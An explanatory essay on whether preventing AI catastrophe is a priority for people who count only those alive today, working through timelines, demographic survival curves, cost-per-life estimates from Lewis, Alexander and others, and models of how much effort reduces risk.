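# How the near-termist case for AI risk depends on short timelines and a high probability of catastrophe

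## What is the argument for putting AI risk first without counting future generations?

Many people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if AI wiped out humanity, the loss would include everyone who might otherwise have lived over the coming thousands or millions of years. So many lives would be at stake that even a tiny reduction in the risk looks worth almost any sacrifice. This view is called longtermism.

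Near-termism here means setting priorities by the effects on people alive today, with no weight on future generations. The near-termist case for AI risk is that advanced AI may arrive within a few decades, when most of these people will still be alive, and may then kill everyone. Someone who cares only about today's eight billion people would therefore have the same sort of reason to pay for preventing this as to pay for malaria nets.

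An example from Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, with numbers invented for illustration, shows roughly how much a near-termist gives up. A donor can spend $4,500 on malaria prevention, which saves one child who lives another 70 years, or on preventing global disasters, which raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring a hundred quadrillion further lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds 700 years of life on average, ten times as much as the first. Without those future lives, the second gift is worth less than a millionth of one life. A near-termist therefore can't rely on tiny probabilities. The danger has to be large and fairly close, and money has to reduce it noticeably.

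### Transformative AI, timelines and catastrophe

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky defined it there in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most of what human minds can do, or "superintelligence", which means a system far beyond them. Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. Forecasters use all three terms, and a predicted date for one may not apply to another.

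A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. A proper timeline spreads probability over many years and leaves some for "never", though people often quote a single year.

Catastrophe here means an event that kills all or nearly all of the people alive at the time. Its probability is the chance that transformative AI arrives at all, multiplied by the conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive. If arrival has a 50% chance and the conditional risk is 20%, the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Whether a few survivors could rebuild matters enormously to a longtermist but hardly at all to a near-termist, because a disaster that kills 99% of people is almost as bad for those alive at the time as one that kills everyone. A longtermist may also count a future in which AI takes control but leaves everyone alive and comfortable as an existential catastrophe,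 while a near-termist may see it as a much smaller loss.

### Who counts

Near-termism gets its philosophical support from person-affecting views. Many of these views start from the principle that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person. Thornley, who thinks the apparent advantages of these views are largely illusory, describes several versions that disagree about which people matter. They may differ, for example, on whether to count the death of a girl who is born in 2050 and killed by an AI catastrophe in 2070.

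Philosophers call the view that only people alive now count presentism. On this view, if a catastrophe in 2070 killed someone born after today, her death would not count, but her parents' deaths would if they are alive today and would otherwise still have been alive in 2070. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also confines his analysis to existing people. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, points out that this implies a short time horizon. Preventing a disaster is worth less if it would happen ten years later, because some of the people who count will have died by then and people born since have little moral relevance.

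If we instead count everyone who will exist whatever we do, the girl's death is a harm like any other, but the children she would have had after 2070 still add nothing. Lewis gives the example of planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer, which harms people even though none of them exists yet. But small changes in who meets whom, and when, change who is born, so on a strict reading hardly anyone born decades from now would exist whatever we do. Some philosophers avoid this problem by treating the different people who might be born as counterparts of one another, so that a person's welfare in 2070 matters whoever that person turns out to be.

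A third group counts the next few generations, including people who would never be born if humanity died out. This is more a compromise with longtermism than a person-affecting view, and it can change which cause comes first. A commenter on the forum copy of Neel Nanda's 2022 post *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* supposed that $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and counted seven generations of eight billion people. On those assumptions, saving a life costs about $1,780, compared with roughly $4,500 for a good malaria programme. Counting only the eight billion people alive now raises the first figure to $12,500, so malaria prevention saves lives more cheaply.

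Near-termism in the strict sense counts only people alive now, which makes it the hardest test for AI risk to pass.

### The four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Transformative AI arrives while many of today's people are still alive.
2. It has a real chance of killing them.
3. Money spent now can lower that chance.
4. No other use of the money would save as many of them.

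*“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022) is the best-known statement of the case. Scott Alexander, a blogger, wrote it for the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. He took his dates from Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, which gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In wording he called deliberately inflammatory, he warned that if you are under about 50, AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know". The age limit roughly fits the forecast, since someone who was 50 in 2022 would be 80 in 2052, but the forecast also left a 50% chance that transformative AI would come later or not at all.

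These dates are now outdated. In the discussion under *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, a 2024 LessWrong post, the post's writer remarked that many people's timelines had already shortened dramatically since Alexander wrote. On the first premise, the writer observes in the post that people who begin by denying that AGI would kill anyone often turn out, in conversation, to believe that it won't be built in their lifetimes, and so have never given the danger much thought. The evidence is one person's conversations, but if the pattern is common, much of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be is really about when it will be built.

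Alexander gave much less support for the last two premises. He noted that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, and that charities like those recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones, could save that many for about $30 million. So AI work saves more lives in expectation if $30 million lowers the risk by more than 0.0001 percentage points. Alexander thought it could "probably do much better", but he gave no estimate to support this claim, and the whole comparison depends on it.

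He also thought that longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" would rarely disagree in practice. The philosopher William MacAskill, replying under Alexander's post, called any such agreement fragile because AI progress might slow considerably over the following ten years, making the near-term danger look smaller. People who had joined because they feared for their own lives would then have no particular reason to stay, whereas a longtermist would move on to whatever else protected the future.

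### Is a 1% risk enough?

Two months before Alexander, Nanda (2022) wrote in *Post 45* that he thought either of two claims would justify most of what effective altruists were doing about existential risk: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, described himself as vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views and not really a longtermist. He meant the 1% as a lower bound, and his own estimate for AI was 10–20%, with high uncertainty.

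Part of Nanda's reasoning was that it is hard to persuade newcomers of many strange ideas at once. He would rather they accept the claim that AI is dangerous than a theory about people who don't exist yet.

As a claim about priorities, though, "1% is enough" covers only the first two premises, and the first only loosely. A young adult can expect to outlive most people alive today, so a risk within a young adult's lifetime includes catastrophes that many people alive today would not live to suffer. The claim also leaves out whether money can reduce the risk. A critic in the forum discussion argued that an important problem isn't sufficient, because you also need a good plan for bringing the 1% down. Not everyone in the field believes that most research sold as AI safety lowers the risk, and some fear that careless work raises it.

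The missing parts are easier to see once the premises become a multiplication:

deaths averted = people alive × catastrophe probability × relative reduction in the risk

If a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people has a probability of 10%, a programme that removes one hundredth of the risk lowers it to 9.9% and averts 8 million deaths in expectation. If the probability is 1%, the same programme lowers it to 0.99% and averts 800,000.

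"In expectation" means on average over all the ways things might go. Such a programme will most likely save nobody, because there was never going to be a catastrophe or because one happens anyway. Nanda accepts that people can reasonably object to spending heavily on such odds, though he notes that nobody would tolerate a bridge or an aeroplane with a 0.1% chance of failing.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether "a 1% reduction" is relative or absolute. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, whatever the initial risk, which is ten times the first figure above and a hundred times the second. Eight billion is also an upper limit, because anyone who dies of something else before AI arrives isn't counted. If half of today's people have died by then, 8 million becomes 4 million.

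Because these factors multiply, a single low one can make the product small. The longtermist case holds at much lower probabilities. One commenter on Alexander's post thought that for longtermists AI would remain an extremely important problem, perhaps the most important, even if its risk over the next 30 years were only one in a thousand. He thought the urgency for near-termists depends on a risk of around one percent or tens of percent, and he found the published arguments for numbers that high brittle.

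### Three meanings of "worth it"

People who disagree about whether AI risk is "worth" working on often have different standards in mind. The benchmark here is the cost of saving a life through the best alternative use of the money. This section assumes that cost is $4,500, the malaria figure given earlier.

AI risk work is *worth funding* if its benefits exceed its costs. For a government willing to pay a million dollars to save one citizen, the work could pass this test even at a far higher cost per life than a malaria charity would accept. The work is *competitive* if its cost per life saved is within a factor of ten of the benchmark, or between $450 and $45,000. It is *clearly first* if it is at least ten times better than the benchmark, at $450 or less per life. This last test requires a tenfold lead because the estimates are so rough that a smaller lead could disappear when someone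 revises them.

In 2018, Lewis estimated that reducing the risk of extinction from all causes would cost an average of about $9,200 per year of life saved. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project costing $1 billion a year that would remove a hundredth of that risk. He called this a good buy, since it compares well with what rich countries pay at the margin for health care, but thought it unlikely to be the best buy. Malaria prevention costs about $64 per year of life, assuming it takes $4,500 to save a child with 70 years ahead. On Lewis's numbers, reducing extinction risk is therefore worth funding but far from competitive with malaria prevention. He added that people who think the risk is especially high, or easier to reduce, could reach a different conclusion.

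MacAskill holds two of these positions, which are compatible. In his reply to Alexander, he said that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. He also doubted that near-termists and longtermists agree on what is best to do.

It is less clear whether Nanda puts AI risk first. His post says that a person could accept his arguments and still justifiably consider climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem, though he would disagree. A critic in the forum discussion objected that if longtermism is what makes AI "most important" as opposed to "just" very important, it can't be an unnecessary distraction. Nanda replied that putting AI or pandemics ahead of the alternatives was "kinda obviously" right for the next 200 years, and probably for the next 50. A 1% risk doesn't establish that ranking without estimates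 of costs and timing.

Another participant, who was in a position to work on AI safety, conceded that donors should perhaps prefer GiveWell's charities. But he said that money is very hard to turn into useful research, so someone able to do the research might still do more good by doing it than by earning money to give away.

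## How quickly does the loss to living people shrink as AI arrives later?

The later AI arrives, the fewer of today's eight billion people will still be alive for a catastrophe to kill. Those it does kill will also lose fewer years of life, because they will be older.

Two quantities measure these effects. The survival share, S(T), is the fraction of people alive today who will still be alive in T years. Remaining life-years, L(T), is the average number of years that people alive today will live after year T, counting zero for those who have died by then. If a catastrophe in year T would kill everyone, multiplying S(T) by today's population gives the number of today's people who would die in it, and multiplying L(T) by today's population gives the total years of life they would lose.

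If three people have 10, 40 and 70 years left to live and AI kills everyone today, they lose an average of 40 years each. If it happens in 30 years, the first person is already dead and the other two lose 10 and 40 years. S, the share still alive, is then two thirds, but L, the average loss across all three, is 16.7 years, less than half of the original 40. If it happens in 60 years, S is one third and L is 3.3 years.

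L falls faster than S because delay means that fewer people are still alive when AI arrives and that those who are have fewer years left to lose. If AI arrives a year later, S falls only by the share of people who die during that year. L falls by nearly a full year for everyone alive at the start of that year, because they live through time that the catastrophe would otherwise have taken. Mathematically, the slope of L at T is −S(T), so L(T) is the area under the survival curve from T onwards.

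### A simple model

Suppose that the remaining lifespans of today's people are spread evenly from 0 to 90 years, so that the same number of them die in each of the next 90 years. Then S(T) = 1 − T/90. Those still alive at T have anywhere from 0 to 90 − T years left, which is (90 − T)/2 on average. Multiplying the share alive by their average gives

L(T) = (1 − T/90) × (90 − T)/2 = (90 − T)²/180

If AI arrives now (T = 0), a catastrophe would take an average of 45 years of life from each person alive today. If it arrives in 45 years, half of those people will still be alive, but the loss averaged over everyone alive today falls to a quarter, or 11.25 years. If it arrives in 75 years, a sixth will still be alive, and the loss falls to under 3% of the original 45 years.

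In this model, the share of life-years left is the square of the share of people left. Half the people die within 45 years, but half the life-years are gone after only about 26. So someone who counts life-years should respond to a change in timelines much sooner than someone who counts deaths.

### Real populations

The real figures depend on how many people there are of each age and how likely they are to survive. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives the world's age structure for 2026, and GeoRank's *life expectancy* gives survival by age. Both take their data from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the latest edition of the UN's population projections. Applying the survival rates to each five-year age group, and assuming that death rates stay at their 2026 level, gives roughly these results:

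| AI arrives in | S(T), simple model | S(T), UN data | L(T) in years, simple model | L(T) in years, UN data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 100% | 45.0 | 44.8 |
| 10 years | 89% | 92% | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| 25 years | 72% | 76% | 23.5 | 22.6 |
| 45 years | 50% | 50% | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| 60 years | 33% | 30% | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 75 years | 17% | 11% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The simple model works well for the first few decades but then overestimates how many of today's people are still alive. It assumes that 1.1% of today's people die every year. The actual rate starts at about 0.8%, or 64 million deaths among 8.3 billion people, and rises to about 1.4% a year between 45 and 60 years from now, as today's large young generations grow old. The model therefore overstates the life-years at stake by more than a quarter if AI arrives in 60 years and by almost half if it arrives in 75. It also doesn't show how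 the loss is divided by age. If AI arrives in 45 years, about three quarters of the remaining life-years will belong to people who are now under 20, although they make up only a third of today's population.

For a programme that removes one hundredth of a 10% risk, the number of deaths averted falls from 8 million to about 6 million if the catastrophe would come in 25 years, and to about 4 million if it would come in 45. Each death averted also saves fewer years of life. People alive today who are still living in 25 years will have an average of 30 years left. That average falls to 20 for those still living in 45 years and to between 7 and 8 for those still living in 75, whereas a child saved from malaria has around 70 years left. Work on AI risk therefore looks better when compared by lives saved than by years of life saved, and the difference grows the later the catastrophe is expected.

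Holding death rates fixed slightly understates the loss, because the United Nations expects global life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. Population projections for 2050 give a check on the effect, since everyone aged 25 or over that year will have been born by 2025. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) uses the same UN projections and puts the number of people under 25 in 2050 at 3.25 billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts the total at 9.66 billion. The remaining 6.41 billion are 78% of those alive in 2025, compared with the 76% that fixed death rates give after 25 years.

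Population projections are quite reliable over 10 to 30 years, according to the World Economic Forum (2017), and demographers can estimate well what share of today's people will have died by 2050. Estimates of the share still alive after 60 or 75 years are less reliable. Falling death rates would probably raise these later figures by a larger proportion, though from a very low base, and medicine that let people live far longer would invalidate them.

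### Estimates that count all of today's population

Estimates that use a risk "this century" can easily overlook this. One estimate in a forum discussion among effective altruists assumed that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, with the total risk at 3% over the century. Multiplying that reduction by eight billion people gives 2.4 million lives, or about $104,000 each. A commenter objected that this overstates the value of the work on a person-affecting view, because over a century people who don't count on that view gradually replace those who do, and those who remain get older. The commenter added that allowing for this would strengthen the original poster's conclusion that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people.

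The commenter didn't say how large the error is, but we can estimate it roughly from the survival figures. If the catastrophe is equally likely in every year of the century, S(T) averages about 45%. The programme then saves about 1.1 million of today's people instead of 2.4 million, and the cost per life rises to around $230,000. The correction in life-years is larger, because L(T) averages about 13 years over the century, less than a third of its starting value.

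How much this matters for AI depends on when the danger comes. If the whole risk is spread evenly over the next 25 years, S(T), the share of today's people still alive at time T, averages 89%. Multiplying by today's population then overstates deaths by about an eighth and life-years by about a third. The objection therefore greatly weakens an estimate for a slow, steady risk but has little effect on one that assumes short timelines. Actual forecasts are not spread so evenly, and many give some probability to dates so late that hardly any of today's people would be alive.

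Another participant pointed out that the objection also applies to some of the alternatives. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and about two years, so a campaign for better housing mostly helps birds that haven't hatched yet. On a strict presentist view, most or all of its benefit disappears. Health charities lose much less. They help many young children, but donors expect them to spend the money within a year or two, so nearly everyone they save is already alive. In a comparison with malaria prevention, then, almost the whole correction applies to work on AI risk.

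### One person's risk

In 2022 a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in the UK applied the same kind of reasoning to himself. He worked on AI safety and was annoyed that people called it a longtermist cause. He wanted to compare his chance of being killed by AI in the next 30 years with his chance of dying from anything else.

He took the chance of AGI arriving in each year from Cotra's forecast and the chance of dying from other causes from UK life tables. He took a conditional risk of 7.9% from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and applied it to every year. Multiplying each year's chance of AGI by 7.9% and adding up the results to 2052 gave a 3.7% chance that AI would kill him. His chance of dying from anything else came to 5.3%, so AI made up 41% of his total chance of dying within 30 years. No other single cause accounts for more than about a quarter of the 5.3%, so on these figures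 AI was easily his most likely cause of death.

He thought the inputs might well be biased upwards, because few people outside the effective altruism movement had seriously studied either question, and most of those who had were already inclined to worry. Even so, his own guesses were higher, at a 25% conditional risk and a 50% chance of AGI by 2040.

A commenter pointed out that the spreadsheet mistakenly counted some futures in which AI killed him after he had already died of something else. This is the same mistake as leaving out S(T), but for one person. Correcting it makes little difference at age 23, since he had about a 95% chance of surviving the 30 years.

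AI's share of a person's risk of death falls sharply with age. If we keep his 3.7% but use GeoRank's world survival rates, a 20-year-old has a 6.4% chance of dying from other causes in the next 30 years, so AI makes up 37% of the total risk. A 40-year-old's chance of dying from other causes is 23%, which lowers AI's share to 14%. For a 60-year-old, that chance is 78% and AI's share is under 5%. The spreadsheet mistake starts to matter at this age. Correcting it lowers the share to about 3% if AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the 30 years.

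The same commenter's more basic complaint was that the 30-year limit makes sense only for someone who places no value on being alive after 2052. Dying young is unlikely even on these assumptions, and those who do die young tend to die of the things that kill young people. A young man is much more likely to be killed by a bus than by Alzheimer's disease before 2052, but that doesn't mean he should worry more about buses. The man replied that dying young is considerably worse than dying old because it takes more years of life, and that he had meant to show that the danger concerned living people, not to offer a purely selfish reason to work on it.

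Counting expected years lost avoids the problem because it needs no cut-off date. On GeoRank's figures, if a catastrophe happened 25 years from now, today's 5-year-old would lose an average of 47 years of life, after allowing for the chance of dying before then. A 20-year-old would lose 33 years, a 40-year-old 15 and a 60-year-old under 3. If it happened in 45 years instead, the 5-year-old would lose about 28 years, the 20-year-old about 15 and the 40-year-old about 2. The 5-year-old gains more years from the twenty-year delay than the 40-year-old does, but the delay removes only about two fifths of the 5-year-old's loss, compared with more than four fifths of the 40-year-old's. L(T) is the average of these losses over everyone alive today.

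He answered "probably not" when asked whether this made AI safety obviously the most important cause on a person-affecting view. Its ranking would also depend on how tractable the problem is, what the work costs, and how many people alive today would still be living at each date. He expected the argument to succeed if people gave the long-term future even two to ten times as much weight as the present.

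### If people born later also count

The analysis so far leaves out people who aren't born yet. Counting them can remove most of the effect that AI's arrival date has on the size of the loss. The figures below, in billions, use the UN's population projections. The last column adds everyone who would have been born by 2126 if the catastrophe hadn't happened, assuming births stay at about 130 million a year, close to the 132 million expected for 2026.

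| Catastrophe in | Today's people who would die | Everyone who would die | Everyone who would die, plus births prevented by 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 20.6 |
| 2051 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| 2071 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| 2086 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 15.5 |
| 2101 | just under 1 | 10.2 | 13.4 |

Under presentism, which counts only people alive today, moving the catastrophe from 2036 to 2101 reduces the number of deaths that matter by seven eighths. If everyone alive at the time counts, the number rises instead, because the world's population keeps growing for most of the period. A catastrophe in 2101 would then be more than ten times as bad as it is under presentism.

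The life-years in L(T) can only fall, since nobody joins the group of people alive today, while the average years left to everyone alive at a given date can rise or fall, because new children keep arriving and people live longer. The United Nations expects people aged 65 or over to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s, which pulls the average down. But longer lives can more than offset this, Sanderson and Scherbov argue in *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*, using historical data and forecasts for Germany, Japan and the United States.

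The number of "people who will exist anyway" depends on how strictly the phrase is read. On the strict reading, the only unborn people certain to qualify are those already conceived. They add roughly 100 million to today's 8.3 billion, so the answer is almost the same as on presentism. On a looser reading, the people alive in 2071 are treated as counterparts of whoever else might have been born, so all 10.2 billion count. For a catastrophe in that year, the looser reading counts 2.4 times as many deaths as the strict one, and better AI forecasts would not settle which reading is right.

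The size of the action also affects which future people would exist anyway. A small research grant changes the lives of a few people at first, and nobody can say how long its effects on who meets whom, and when, would take to alter births on the other side of the world. A ten-year international ban on building advanced AI would soon change jobs, travel and incomes almost everywhere. A girl born in 2035 might therefore exist whether or not the grant is made, even though her existence depends on whether the ban is passed. It would be strange if her death in 2071 counted as a reason for the grant but not for the ban.

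Which people count depends partly on when the catastrophe happens. If AI kills everyone in 2070, its victims will include people born in 2060, but if it does so in 2050, those people will never exist. A donor who is unsure of the date therefore can't know in advance whom to count.

Presentism avoids these puzzles, but its answer changes as time passes. By 2036, about 1.3 billion people who aren't alive now will be, and from then on a presentist will care about them as much as about anyone else. She can predict this today but must still give them no weight. One participant in the forum discussion remarked that this makes it awkward to plan a career. If a student starts a four-year degree to help young children, many of the children she will eventually help may not count when she makes the decision.

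The loss shrinks more slowly for people who also count the next few generations, including those who would never be born after a catastrophe. If they count births only up to 2126, the loss is about a third smaller for a catastrophe in 2101 than for one in 2036, because the later catastrophe prevents fewer of those births. But they could just as well count a fixed number of generations from the date of the catastrophe. The loss would then hardly depend on the date, and a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2100 would give them almost no reason to think the stakes are lower.

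## How does a lower probability of catastrophe weaken the case?

People who quote a single percentage for "the risk from AI" may mean either the conditional risk, which assumes that transformative AI arrives, or the overall probability of catastrophe, which doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, which makes the overall probability of catastrophe 10%. Leaving aside people who die of something else first, removing one hundredth of this risk averts 8 million deaths in expectation. A reader who mistakes the 20% for the overall probability will get 16 million. A reader who mistakes the 10% for the risk if AI arrives will halve it again and get 4 million, so two readers of the same forecast can reach estimates that differ by a factor of four.

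A risk estimate that covers a long period can also make a small risk to people alive today look large. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed the economist Ezra Karger about his research on disagreements over existential risk. According to its *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, one conclusion is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. If such a sceptic put the risk at 30% over the whole period but only 1% before 2100, a near-termist would use the 1% figure, because it is closer to the risk that people alive today face.

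### Lewis's estimate for a 1% risk

Lewis's 2018 estimate shows the case at a low probability of catastrophe. He began with 7.6 billion people, an average age of 38, and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died at once, each person would lose an average of 32.5 years, or 247 billion years in total. He then spread a 1% risk of extinction evenly over a century, or one in ten thousand each year. Spending $1 billion in a given year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million.

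Reducing the risk by one in a million saves 247,000 of the 247 billion years of life, at about $4,000 each. Lewis gives the reduction as 1.3 in a million, which saves about 330,000 years at about $3,000 each. His figures probably differ because he entered ranges instead of single numbers. For the share of the risk removed, for example, he entered 0.5% to 2%, which averages slightly more than 1%.

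His published mean is $9,200, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000. It is so much higher than $3,000 mainly because his simulation calculates the cost per year of life saved for each possible outcome and then averages those costs. If $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 or 560,000 years of life, it saves 330,000 on average, at about $3,000 each. But the cost per year is $10,000 in the first case and about $1,800 in the second, which average $5,900. Averaging costs gives extra weight to the cases in which the money saves few years. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should divide the cost by the expected number of years saved, so the $3,000 figure is more relevant.

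Lewis described the 32.5 years as very naive. It comes from subtracting people's average age from life expectancy at birth, but people who have already reached a given age will, on average, live beyond that life expectancy. On the UN's figures, people alive today have an average of 44.8 years left. Using that number lowers his costs by about a quarter, to around $2,200 or $6,700.

Timing works in the other direction, because Lewis thought that views which count only existing people have a short time horizon. He also thought extinction was plausibly less likely now than later in the century, which would make his estimate too favourable. A commenter calculated that, counting only people alive in 2018, spending the money on the risk ten years later would raise the cost per year of life from about $9,000 to $12,000. UN data on remaining life-years imply a similar increase, of about 27%.

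Lewis thought people should be suspicious of any estimate that made reducing extinction risk the best use of money on a person-affecting view. His own estimate made it a good use of money, but not the best. Even at $3,000, a year of life saved by reducing extinction risk costs nearly fifty times as much as one saved by preventing malaria.

### An estimate a thousand times lower

In 2017, a commenter on Plant's *Intuition Jousting* (2017), a post about how effective altruists argue, reached a very different figure of $125 per life saved. He supposed that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion for safety research would remove 1% of that risk, which would save an expected 8 million of 8 billion people. He compared the $125 with $3,000 to more than $7,000 per life for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets.

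He offered this as something a person very worried about AI could reasonably believe, and said he was probably not quite so optimistic about the work himself. He still preferred work on AI to poverty reduction for helping the present generation. His comment came up again a year later in the discussion of Lewis's estimate.

Lewis's numbers come to about $132,000 per life, because removing a one-in-a-million risk to 7.6 billion people saves 7,600 of them for $1 billion. Three inputs account for the whole difference:

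| | Lewis | 2017 comment | Effect on cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 1% over 100 years | 10% over 50 years | 10 times |
| Cost of removing a hundredth of the risk | $100 billion | $1 billion | 100 times |
| People who could die | 7.6 billion | 8 billion | 1.05 times |
| Cost per life saved | $132,000 | $125 | about 1,050 times |

The disagreement about probability accounts for only a factor of ten. The larger factor comes from the cost, because Lewis assumed that someone would have to spend $1 billion every year for a century, whereas the 2017 commenter assumed a single payment.

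One participant in the discussion misread Lewis as saying that one payment would lower the risk for the whole century, and got a cost of about $40 per year of life. Lewis replied that if this were true, his results would be a hundred times better. They would improve less for a presentist, because many people alive today will die before the later years of protection. People alive today have an average of about 13 remaining life-years across the century, so the cost would be about $100 per year of life. This is close to the $64 for malaria prevention, even though the risk is only 1%.

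The $125 estimate also needs adjusting for people who die before the catastrophe. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over 50 years, on average about three quarters of the people alive today would still be alive when the catastrophe happened, and they would have fewer years left to lose. Averaged over everyone alive today, the loss falls to 24 years. The cost becomes about $170 per life, or a little over $5 per year of life. AI risk work would clearly rank first by either measure. The commenter might not accept the whole adjustment, since he also wanted to help people who would be born during his lifetime.

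Lewis thought his figures were conservative by the standards of people who worked on extinction risk. Someone who thinks the danger is ten times greater, or ten times easier to reduce, should divide his costs by ten. He pointed out that most of the remaining disagreement is then about facts rather than about whether future people count.

### Does the same effort achieve more when the risk is higher?

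A high risk isn't enough to make work on it valuable, because the work may not change anything. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) applies this to Pascal's muggings, which are arguments for making a sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging depends on how likely a person's work is to make a difference, not on how likely the catastrophe is. Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference is large enough that it isn't one, partly because most people are only a few introductions away from someone who runs an AI company or makes policy.

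Both the $125 estimate and Lewis's assume that a given effort removes a fixed share of the risk, so the benefit is proportional to the risk. At the 2017 commenter's price of $1 billion to remove one hundredth of the risk, the cost per life is $125 if the risk is 10%, $1,250 if it is 1% and $12,500 if it is 0.1%.

Assuming that the work removes a fixed share of the risk is reasonable when the risk is low, but it implies that the work does most good when catastrophe is almost certain. In that case, there may be many separate ways to fail, and preventing one leaves the others. Suppose twenty AI systems each have an independent 11% chance of killing everyone, which makes the total risk about 90%. Making one system perfectly safe lowers the total by only 1.2 percentage points, whereas removing a twentieth of the risk would lower it by 4.5. If each system's chance is 0.05%, the total is about 1%,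 and making one safe removes almost exactly a twentieth of it.

One could instead assume that effort changes the odds by a fixed proportion. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 90% risk means odds of 9 to 1. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses such a model to study humanity's chances of surviving and of reaching a very good future. In the model, each unit of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, α, whatever the starting odds.

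If x is the log-odds and p the probability, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope of p with respect to x is p(1 − p), so a small unit of effort that shifts the log-odds by α changes the probability by about α × p(1 − p). The formula is the same whether p is the probability of catastrophe or of survival, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves it unchanged.

The table below compares a programme that removes 1% of the conditional risk with one that lowers the odds by 1%. It assumes that transformative AI is certain to arrive while all eight billion people are alive.

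| Conditional risk, p | p(1 − p) | Deaths averted by removing 1% of the risk | Deaths averted by lowering the odds by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |
| 10% | 0.09 | 8 million | 7 million |
| 50% | 0.25 | 40 million | 20 million |
| 90% | 0.09 | 72 million | 7 million |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 79 million | 0.8 million |

When the risk is low, the two models hardly differ. In both, the work is about a tenth as valuable at a 1% risk as at a 10% risk. They diverge when the risk is high. On the log-odds model, the near-termist case needs a risk that is substantial but not close to certain, and the same work is equally valuable whether the conditional risk is 20% or 80%.

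Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who considers catastrophe close to inevitable, wrote in a passage quoted in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that when the prospects are bad enough, doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". Those figures are rounded, and raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% would still save 8 million people in expectation. But doubling the odds of survival when the risk is 50% would save 1.3 billion.

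In this model, p has to be the risk of catastrophe conditional on AI arriving, because safety research usually changes what AI does when it arrives rather than whether it arrives. If arrival has a 50% chance and the conditional risk is 90%, the correct multiplier is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1), or 0.045. Using the overall probability of 45% as p instead gives 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475, which overstates the benefit more than fivefold. This mistake would not affect the result under the fixed-share model, which depends only on the product of the two probabilities.

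The reason for uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe matters too. Forethought compares two city council votes that each seem to have an even chance of passing. In one, the members are undecided and open to persuasion. In the other, they will follow a mayor who has already decided, but nobody outside knows which way. Lobbying is more likely to work in the first.

In the same way, someone who is sure that the conditional risk, p, is 50% gets 0.25 from the formula p(1 − p). Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 95% also expects a 50% risk, but gets only 0.0475. In general, the expected benefit is proportional to m(1 − m) minus the variance of p, where m is the average of p. A 10% average of the views of a few people who are nearly certain of catastrophe and many who dismiss it can therefore give much less reason to act than a 10% everyone agrees on.

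Forethought treats this as a modest correction. It expects a smaller penalty for survival than for flourishing, because humanity has some evidence about survival, such as nuclear near misses. It also warns that α varies enormously from one problem to another. If the conditional risk is low because AI is easy to make safe, a little money might change the odds a lot, and the case would be stronger than the low risk alone implies.

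### Catastrophes that don't kill everyone

Many estimates of the probability of catastrophe include futures in which people lose control to AI but stay alive. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that people lose control and expects AI to kill everyone in half of those cases, the probability of a fatal catastrophe is 10%. A near-termist weighs the other 10% by how much worse life becomes for people alive today over the years they have left.

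If losing control made those years a tenth less valuable, the non-fatal cases would add the equivalent of one percentage point, for a total of 11%. If people lived as well as before, the non-fatal cases would add nothing. They would add more than the fatal cases only if people's lives became worse than death. In this example, a near-termist who takes the whole 20% from a longtermist's estimate will therefore usually overstate the danger by almost a factor of two.

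A 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity means as many expected deaths as a 1% chance of one that kills everyone.

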